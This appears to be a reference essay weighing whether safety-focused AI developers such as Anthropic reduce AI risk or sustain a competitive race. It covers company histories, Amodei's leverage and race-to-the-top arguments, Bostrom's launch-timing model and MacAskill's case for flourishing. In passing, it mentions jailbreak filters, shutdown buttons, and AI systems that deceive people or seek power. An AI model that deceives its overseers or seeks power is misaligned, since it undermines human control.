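# Work on AI risk as the condition of a good future, and the charge that safety-focused AI companies sustain the race

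## What are the two positions and how did they arise?

A safety-focused AI developer builds some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time and gives reducing AI's dangers as a main reason for doing so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states this strategy most fully. Two older companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), have given related reasons for their work. Critics, including some former employees, say these companies speed up the development they warn about.

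The leaders of the companies speak plainly about the danger. The transcript in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) shows that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that humanity does not survive it) real but not imminent. He guessed that things would go very well, with perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that they go wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told TIME the same year that he did not know what life would look like if people survived the development of superintelligent AI. According to Hagy (2023), Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out, both think that AI could wipe out humanity, and each wants to be first to build a superintelligence that stays on humanity's side.

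### The builders and their critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out the current form of the builders' position. He argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how developers train, test and restrain their models and on how governments oversee them, so the odds aren't fixed, and good choices can make the risk very small and let the benefits arrive. Because several actors can build powerful AI, a careful company can, in his view, reduce the danger from everyone's models by publishing safety methods that others adopt and by making responsible conduct an advantage in hiring and sales. He calls this the "race to the top".

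Critics hold that a company cannot stay at the frontier, the small group of most capable models and their makers, without joining a race. In a race, developers or states move faster, or take less care, because they fear that a rival will get ahead. In the critics' view, a safety-minded company gives the others one more rival to compete with, and its good intentions give the whole enterprise undeserved respectability.

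Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, made the charge bluntly. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed, pointed out that the builders themselves admit the threat, and announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon's testimony is good evidence about priorities inside the companies, but weaker evidence about whether the world would be safer if Anthropic had never existed, because he was in no better position to observe that than anyone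 else.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic makes the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. Amodei claims it does, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and he now wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His claim is about a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens given an action and what would have happened without it. A critic can grant that Anthropic takes more care than its rivals and still deny that it lowers the overall risk.

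### Research, warning and building

Much of the argument goes astray because people use "AI safety" for three activities that need not go together.

Risk research is the study of how AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or what is good, even when nobody is watching. Legg's safety team at DeepMind works on this problem. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* mentions one of the team's earlier projects, a "big red button" for switching off machines that behave in unwanted ways.

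Public warning means telling citizens and governments that the danger exists, as Coxon did in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. It does not require a laboratory. Huamani notes that sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about catastrophe to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his fears were a marketing stunt.

Building frontier models in the name of safety differs from the other two activities because it makes AI systems more capable, whatever else it achieves. Linking it to them requires an extra premise, which OpenAI stated openly in its 2018 Charter. The company wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of capabilities to deal with AI's effects on society, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." Someone who doubts that premise can want far more risk research while also wanting much less frontier model building.

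Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, an organisation that polls Americans about AI, takes that side. He told TIME that the risks Legg acknowledges are enormous and justify halting the development of ever more powerful AI. Colson's objection is to the models that Legg's employer trains. It gives no reason to stop Legg's research on making AI behave, and anyone who wants a halt has good reason to want that research to continue during it. A government can also study AI's risks and advise on them without training a frontier model of its own. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* recounts that David Krueger, a computer scientist who regards large language models as a threat to civilisation, helped set up a British government institute to study the risks of advanced AI and advise officials on worst cases.

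Amodei's career shows the same distinction between researching AI's risks and building frontier models. He had begun working on the risks by 2016, and he writes that the lack of easy answers left him with the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all." In 2021 he co-founded a company to build frontier models, a decision that rested on a further argument beyond the case for researching the risks.

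### DeepMind, 2010

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games, founded DeepMind in London with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do nearly every kind of mental work that people do. The journalist Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that the company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

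There is more evidence of ambition than of fear in DeepMind's founding, and the fear came mostly from Legg, who worried that an AI might develop harmful goals on its own. While working as a software engineer, he had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university, where he wrote a doctoral thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence". At DeepMind he raised AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. He recalls that many people then found the subject "completely bonkers".

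DeepMind was not founded in response to a rival company. In 2010 Hassabis presented it as an alternative to two scientific traditions, one that tried to write down all the rules of thought by hand and one that tried to copy the brain's physical wiring. The first money did not come from anyone who wanted caution, either. Peter Thiel, who invested £1.4 million of the initial £2 million, had said a year earlier that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, a runaway improvement of machine intelligence, would take too long to come.

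Control became the pressing question when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in 2014. An anonymous source told Hodson that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board, instead of Google's management, control of any future AGI technology. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. According to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis also hoped that the world's best AI developers would work as one team, as in the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have a competitor to beat.

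### OpenAI, 2015

OpenAI's founding ended that hope. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and heard its plans. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt double-crossed when they then backed a new laboratory.

Lawsuits between Musk and OpenAI have since made the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world and start-up-style pay for the researchers. Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk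 and OpenAI* reproduces both messages.

A month later, Altman detailed the plan in an email to Musk, published by Internal Tech Emails as *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the technology and that the researchers' financial rewards not depend on what they built. Musk agreed to all of it. By November, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published, Altman was proposing bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

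Litigants chose many of these documents to embarrass each other, so the selection is biased, but it still shows clearly what the founders feared. They wrote about the danger of one man or one company controlling AGI at least as much as the danger of a machine that nobody controls. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Musk as writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, but added that the structure Musk was demanding for OpenAI would let Musk become a dictator himself.

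OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, but they soon needed to beat it. According to *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". In July 2017 Sutskever listed what building safe AGI required: the best AI results each year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and an overwhelming hardware advantage. To raise the billions of dollars this would take, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with capped returns in March 2019.

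In its Charter, which came in between, OpenAI tried to reconcile leading AI development with not racing. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and worried that the last stage of development would become a competition with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

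The promise was unusual for a company, and it left OpenAI a good deal of discretion. The Charter named no outside judge of whether a rival shared the right values or was close to success, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman's (2026) new statement of principles, *Our principles*, contains no such promise, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to help a competitor finish first.

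### Anthropic, 2021

Amodei led the work at OpenAI on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. He left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI.

He has explained the departure in two ways. In the 2023 Fortune interview, he described a group inside OpenAI who believed two things more strongly than most people there. They thought models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers put more computing power into them, and that more computing power would not give a model good values, so alignment needed separate work. In a later interview, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he stressed trust, saying that OpenAI's top leaders made the decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, and that he had stopped believing they were sincere. The two accounts are compatible but support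 different conclusions. A technical disagreement about alignment might have justified a research institute, while distrust of the people running a frontier company is a reason to want different people running one.

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it was founded in the belief that AI's impact might match that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and admitted that "we aren't confident it will go well." Amodei nevertheless objects to being called a "doomer." His father died in 2006 of an illness that a new treatment made 95% curable within four years, and he told Big Technology that he gets "really angry" when people say he simply wants to slow things down.

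Musk repeated the pattern in 2023, when he started xAI to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped to create. People disagree about whether founding each of these companies also made the field move faster.

### Who leads in 2026

Anthropic entered the field six years after OpenAI and had reached the front by mid-2026. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the model first on its measure of real-world work tasks, with Anthropic models in three of the top four positions. The model also ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. No Anthropic model had done so since June 2024, according to a post that ProPakistani reproduced.

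Anthropic's rivals remain close. Desmarais put its valuation in April 2026 at $800 billion, level with OpenAI's. In September, Huamani described the two companies as in steep competition, both preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to stay ahead of Chinese developers.

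## Why would work on AI risk be what makes a good future possible?

The best-known argument for working on AI's dangers comes from an essay about AI's benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that he focuses on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a "fundamentally positive future". He was explaining why he and Anthropic talk so much about danger when they expect so much good. Some of his reasons concern tone. A company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist, for instance. But the reason he put first, "Maximize leverage", concerns where effort makes a difference. It has four steps:

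1. Powerful market forces drive AI development, so the technology and many of its benefits will arrive without anyone's special help.
2. Severe harm from AI is the main thing that could stop those benefits from arriving.
3. The risks "are not predetermined and our actions can greatly change their likelihood".
4. Extra effort therefore does the most good when people spend it on reducing risk.

In this picture, risk work provides safety that the market doesn't reward. A company can sell a cure for a disease, but it has nobody to bill for preventing an engineered pandemic, because most of the people it protects are not its customers and will never know. Competition therefore directs money towards new capabilities, and people with motives other than profit have to supply the safety.

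The market supplies some safety. Fortune (2026) pointed out that many of Anthropic's steps against catastrophe also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses want, so Amodei's warnings also serve as marketing. Extra effort should therefore matter most for dangers that customers will not pay to reduce, such as those that fall on third parties or appear only in models not yet released.

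### What the market would deliver

Amodei's forecast is about "powerful AI", which he defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it might achieve in its first five to ten years.

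For medicine, Amodei's answer is 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress. He thinks some obstacles would remain even with more intelligence, because cells grow at their own speed, good data are scarce, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. But he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and he thinks many of these would have come sooner with more talent. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as often, he expects that doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and people could live to about 150.

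Drug companies already have good reason to pursue discoveries like these, and Amodei notes that medicines that work generally reach patients. He is much less confident about the other benefits. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He would like the developing world to grow by 20% a year, but he calls that "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will favour democracy and peace, since it also helps with propaganda and surveillance. He expects that AI will eventually do nearly all work so cheaply that the present economic system stops making sense, and he has no settled idea of what should replace it.

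Amodei therefore limits his claim to "many (not all)" of the benefits. This matters for the leverage argument because someone who cares most about poverty or political freedom can agree with him about the risks and still find plenty of neglected work in spreading the benefits.

Even the medical benefits are less certain than the word "inevitable" suggests. Amodei lists nuclear power and supersonic flight among the useful technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back. He thinks medicine is less likely to be held back, because individuals tend to adopt health technologies when the choice is theirs, while the technologies that societies block tend to depend on collective political decisions. But whether to build powerful AI at all is also a collective political decision, as Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence shows.

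### One percentage point or one year

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, think caution is a bigger obstacle to a good future than the dangers of AI. They say caution delays cures and causes deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known accelerationists, has called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers that phrase more religious than anything he has recently seen from people worried about AI.

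The accelerationists have a serious point about delay, because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that powerful AI would prevent nearly all these deaths if it went well and would kill all eight billion people if it went badly, and that the chance of success is 90%, the optimistic end of Amodei's 2023 guess. Raising that chance to 91% would save 80 million lives on average, which is 1% of eight billion. Getting the same technology a year earlier would save about 56 million, which is 90% of 62 million. The extra safety would save more lives than the earlier arrival, but only enough to justify a wait of about 17 months. If a developer took two years to achieve it, more people would die because of the delay than the extra safety would save.

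That sum counts only people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that counting future generations changes the result enormously. He started with what looks like an argument for haste. The supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way has roughly ten trillion stars, and an advanced civilisation might support ten billion people around each. On his most conservative estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling those stars.

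Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of that future, while a one-year delay loses about one year of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He used "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction or of anything else that would permanently and drastically limit what humanity could become.

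Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting it as a loss when people who might have lived never do. It doesn't require strict utilitarianism, and it still holds if we discount the future somewhat. But many people think that morality is about making life go well for those who exist, and that nobody is wronged by never being born. Bostrom recognized in 2003 that someone with this view would have to weigh safety against speed, since a cure that arrives after a person dies doesn't help them.

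### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out what that view implies. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone stayed below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

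In practice developers can also wait while safety research reduces the risk, so Bostrom's next model looks for the best time to launch. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe. Average life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when that risk has fallen to

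(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

Before that point, another year of safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. After it, waiting costs more than it saves. If the risk is already below this level, the best time to launch is immediately. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk of catastrophe at the start | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
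|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Launching early is usually better when safety research is slow, because waiting achieves little. If the research is very fast, only a short wait is needed, because the work is soon done.

These waiting times are probably too short. The model gives every living person the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That produces the right average of 40 remaining years, but it ignores the fact that most deaths come late in life, so it implies about 200 million deaths a year, roughly three times the real number. This error matters a great deal for short delays. In the model, launching a year earlier at a 90% chance of success adds about 30 years to the average person's expected life, while an extra percentage point of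 safety adds only 14. With the real death rate, the extra safety adds more than the earlier launch. The real rate also lengthens the best wait for a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress from eight months to roughly a decade.

In Bostrom's other refinements, waits get longer if people care less about the distant future or are unwilling to gamble the life they have for a much longer one. They get shorter if life after the launch would be much better than life now. The old, the ill and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least time to wait for it, so giving priority to the worst off would also favour speed. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to work with. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years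 before deploying it at scale.

Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to more than its arithmetic. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper accelerationist and its position abhorrent. He is the kind of existing person the paper is about, and at 58 he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65. A commenter on the online version called the calculation technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy, because it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. The commenter expected people to cite it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a larger moral picture and would not endorse this view on its own. In a preface to the online version, he wrote that he had planned a second analysis focused on minimising existential risk but dropped it because the text was already long.

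The accelerationist objection is strongest against measures that delay AI. It is much weaker against risk research that runs alongside development, because a safer launch on the same date is better for everyone, whether or not future generations count. Even in the model most favourable to speed, each percentage point of safety adds 14 years to average life expectancy. The disagreement is about how much delay to accept for safety, which depends on moral views and on how fast safety research progresses.

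In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of the case for speed. He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" and that "building it too fast is reckless". He adds that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still wants developers to improve their models more slowly than they do now, so he evidently thinks some delay is justified despite the benefits it postpones.

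### Survival and a good future

Some people who care about the long-term future also object that avoiding disaster is too modest an aim. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) separates two ways of improving the future. "Surviving" means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. "Flourishing" means making the future better if humanity survives.

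He illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future it can then expect is only 10% as good as the best one it could achieve. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would give humanity an 80% chance of a future worth 100% instead of 10%, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the future's quality from 10% to only 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

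The case for working on flourishing depends mostly on the low figure of 10%. MacAskill defends that figure at length in the rest of the series, *Better Futures* (2025), arguing that a truly excellent future is a narrow target and that people are unlikely to reach it by default. A world free of disease and poverty could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what was possible. Someone content with that world would put the figure much higher, which shrinks the advantage of working on flourishing. If the chance of survival and the quality of the future are both 80%, the two problems are the same size.

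MacAskill also argues that a world that only just escapes catastrophe is probably badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so the futures that risk work rescues may be worse than average. He says the strongest argument against his position is that it is less clear how much people can do to improve flourishing, though he argues that lasting improvements are possible and that some work towards them can start today. He claims only that work on flourishing is roughly as important as work on risk. In a discussion titled *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he said that flourishing would remain the larger problem as long as the risk of catastrophe this century was below 90%, though the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. Another participant pointed out that a badly misaligned AI might spread through space and destroy other civilisations as well as humanity's.

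If MacAskill is right, Amodei's remark that risks are the "only thing" in the way is too strong. The leverage argument mostly still holds, though. Few companies are likely to earn money by improving the distant future, so that work needs a counterweight just as safety does. Some of it is also safety work. MacAskill wants to prevent a small group from using AI to concentrate power, and Mowshowitz quotes Amodei listing the seizure of power among AI's main dangers. MacAskill also wants developers to make advanced AI accept correction and to give it good values that it can reflect on. A programme aimed only at keeping AI under its owners' control would neglect those values.

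### How much can people reduce the risk?

The leverage argument also fails if nobody can do much about the danger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it in his November 2026 essay. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the belief that competent work and a moderate amount of caution will reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He thinks Amodei has to believe this because nothing else could justify Anthropic's race to the top.

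Mowshowitz grants that careless developers could make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he doubts that the same methods will be enough for superintelligence. He and Amodei also disagree about why an AI might seek power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accuses pessimists of mistaking a vague argument about incentives for proof, and of wrongly assuming that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Mowshowitz replies that they don't assume this, because power helps with almost any goal or mixture of goals.

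Amodei gives good reasons to believe that effort changes the risk. For example, whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests. These reasons give less support to the stronger claim that effort can make the risk "very small". The leverage argument works without showing this, since cutting a 60% risk to 50% saves as many expected lives as cutting an 11% risk to 1%. But Amodei's hopeful picture of the future depends on the stronger claim, and he sounds less sure of it elsewhere. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail, but finds it "deeply unclear" whether its institutions are mature enough for the power AI will give them. If careful engineering would still leave a 50% chance of disaster, the most valuable risk work might be persuading governments to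 stop development.

Another difficulty is that work on AI risk has to deal with several dangers at once. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the arrival of advanced AI could go badly, warns that measures against one bad scenario can make another more likely. Letting only governments and trusted parties use the most capable models would keep the models away from terrorists, but it would also give those few users more power over everybody else. Whether this reduces the total risk depends on which danger is greater, and people who work on AI risk disagree about that.

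Developers may also respond to safer technology by moving faster. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the one-time risk of launching a superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, because they gain from an early launch and ignore most of what future generations would lose. A safety technique that makes launching look tolerable to such actors could lead them to launch sooner. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

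Risk research can still be useful, but its value depends on the kind of research and on who uses the results. For instance, a better test for dangerous behaviour does the most good when a bad result can delay a launch.

### From working on risk to building frontier models

If the leverage argument is sound, it supports work on AI risk, but it gives nobody a reason to train a frontier model.

The argument from leverage assumes that market forces will bring the technology and many of its benefits anyway, which counts against starting another company to supply them. A new frontier developer might bring the benefits slightly sooner, which matters if only existing people count, but that is the accelerationists' reason for building. If future generations count too, even a tiny increase in risk would outweigh the gain. A developer that appeals to leverage therefore has to show that its presence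 at the frontier reduces the danger.

Amodei's separate argument for building concerns who will hold power. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies gain a lead in AI over authoritarian states and bargain from that position. In September 2026 he repeated that refusing to build might leave AI in authoritarian hands. The strategy requires someone to build frontier models, but this alone does not show that a company founded to reduce AI risk should do it.

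Anthropic justifies developing frontier AI as a "calculated bet". In a passage Lawfare quotes, the company argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others who care less about safety. The bet succeeds only if others would build much the same AI without Anthropic, and if Anthropic's presence improves safety more than it speeds up development.

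## Why would a company that fears AI build it at the frontier?

Anthropic's bet can succeed only if a frontier developer can make AI safer in ways that a university, a charity or a regulator cannot. Its leaders and defenders point to five such ways: a frontier company can study the strongest models, show that careful practice is affordable, attract people who care about safety and so put pressure on rivals, influence laws and standards, and tell the public what it learns from the inside. A company could succeed at some of these and fail at others, and not all of them require it to have the best model.

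### Research on the strongest models

In 2023 Anthropic justified building frontier models mainly by the needs of safety research. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that a major reason it existed was its belief that safety researchers need to work on frontier systems. The worst problems might appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. Researchers also have to see how a method's effects change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them could prove it.

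Amodei's later account of that period, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, weakens the argument somewhat. He writes that he saw little sense in calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to work on their alignment felt like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This fits the prediction that the worst problems would show up late, but it also means any harm Anthropic did by joining the competition began years before the main research benefit arrived.

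Researchers can also study a strong model without building one. Amodei has promised to let embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access like an employee's, work inside Anthropic. If every developer did the same, outsiders could study the best models. Anthropic partly answered this point in its 2023 essay, saying that somebody also has to build an organisation that knows how to put new safety research into real products quickly.

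### Making careful practice affordable

Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, is most enthusiastic about this part of the case. He previously ran Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and is married to Anthropic's president. Before he joined the company, he disclosed in *We're not ready* that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He says he is not a neutral party.

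In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky describes taking an idea that might reduce risk, developing it inside a competitive company until it is cheap and practical, and then getting other companies to use it. He compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on its own merits.

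Karnofsky's main example is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to "jailbreak" a model (trick it into giving forbidden help). His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the work this took. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure partners serving Claude on other platforms ran the same filters. A university laboratory could have invented the method but could not have found out whether a large business can operate with it. Karnofsky remains unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

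A careful company spends money and staff time on safety that less careful rivals can spend on competing. People in the field call this a "safety tax". Karnofsky thinks Anthropic has resources to spare for it because some of the most talented people work there specifically to do safety work. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that fiercer competition could soon force Anthropic to spend nearly everything on keeping up. Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility".

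Cheap measures also tend to be ones that customers want anyway. Karnofsky mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method spread throughout the industry, and some people argue that this was because it made AI more useful, which would make it more a commercial innovation than a safety measure. A company at the frontier can show that such measures are profitable, but it is much harder to show that rivals can afford the expensive ones.

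### How the race to the top works

Amodei's phrase "race to the top" is easy to misread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The competition he has in mind is for staff, customers and good publicity, and his example comes from recruiting:

1. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, which he calls X.
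2. A candidate with several offers chooses Anthropic because of X.
3. Amodei asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason.
4. After a few recruits have done so, the other companies become "much more interested in X".

Amodei says this happens "almost without fail" and that customers and the media sometimes create the same pressure. He likens it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each person acts for their own reasons and nobody directs the overall effect, so people underestimate it.

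The example is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes a one-sided contest, with Anthropic hiring top engineers away from both companies. Rivals were responding with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements. A company that loses a recruit over X can therefore respond by adopting X or by offering the next recruit more money.

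Pay also makes it harder to tell why people choose Anthropic. In 2026 The Next Web reported that the engineer Gergely Orosz found it strange for Anthropic to complain that people were joining for the money, since it reportedly paid more than any other AI laboratory. If money decides where researchers go, rivals can learn little about safety from their departures.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but sees how it could mislead rival companies. A candidate who turns down a rival for Anthropic and wants to fit in there has a reason to praise one of Anthropic's safety practices whether or not it mattered to them, which gives the rival a false impression of the practice's importance. Mowshowitz thinks the results are usually good anyway. They would be bad if the practice was fashionable but useless, because rivals would spend their safety budgets on it.

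Amodei is recalling his own experience, and he claims only that rivals became interested. Establishing whether they later adopted the practices, and whether they would have done so without Anthropic, requires evidence from the rivals. Anthropic, for its part, has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

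### Influence over laws and public knowledge

Politicians also listen to companies at the frontier. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that nonprofits have the advantage of seeming neutral, but that politicians often want to know how a rule will affect business and the economy, and companies can tell them. He also found that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, and that they find it much easier to require something developers already do.

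The best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, note that policies of this kind became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky admitted early in 2026 that lawmakers had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions.

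If lawmakers mostly require what companies already do, the companies' own choices limit regulation, which favours rules that the industry finds comfortable. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that Anthropic was not pushing for strong rules as hard as its own reasoning implied. By that reasoning, if competition prevents one company from being safe enough alone, regulation that binds all of them should be near the top of Anthropic's agenda. Amodei has since published his own proposals for such a law.

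A developer can inform the public whatever its rivals do. It sees how millions of people use its models and how the models behave in tests, and it can publish what it finds. Anthropic built Clio, a system for studying trends in how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Since February 2026 it has also been committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead with development. Williams and Freund found no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. They also pointed out that Anthropic is, for now, "grading its own homework", because it largely judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

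### Does the company have to lead?

Amodei concedes that leading makes the race to the top work better but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz builds his objection on that concession. He argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and is drawing its rivals into both. That might be a good trade if the safety practices at "the top" were good enough, but he considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He therefore thinks the industry will reach the danger sooner, with safeguards that will fail.

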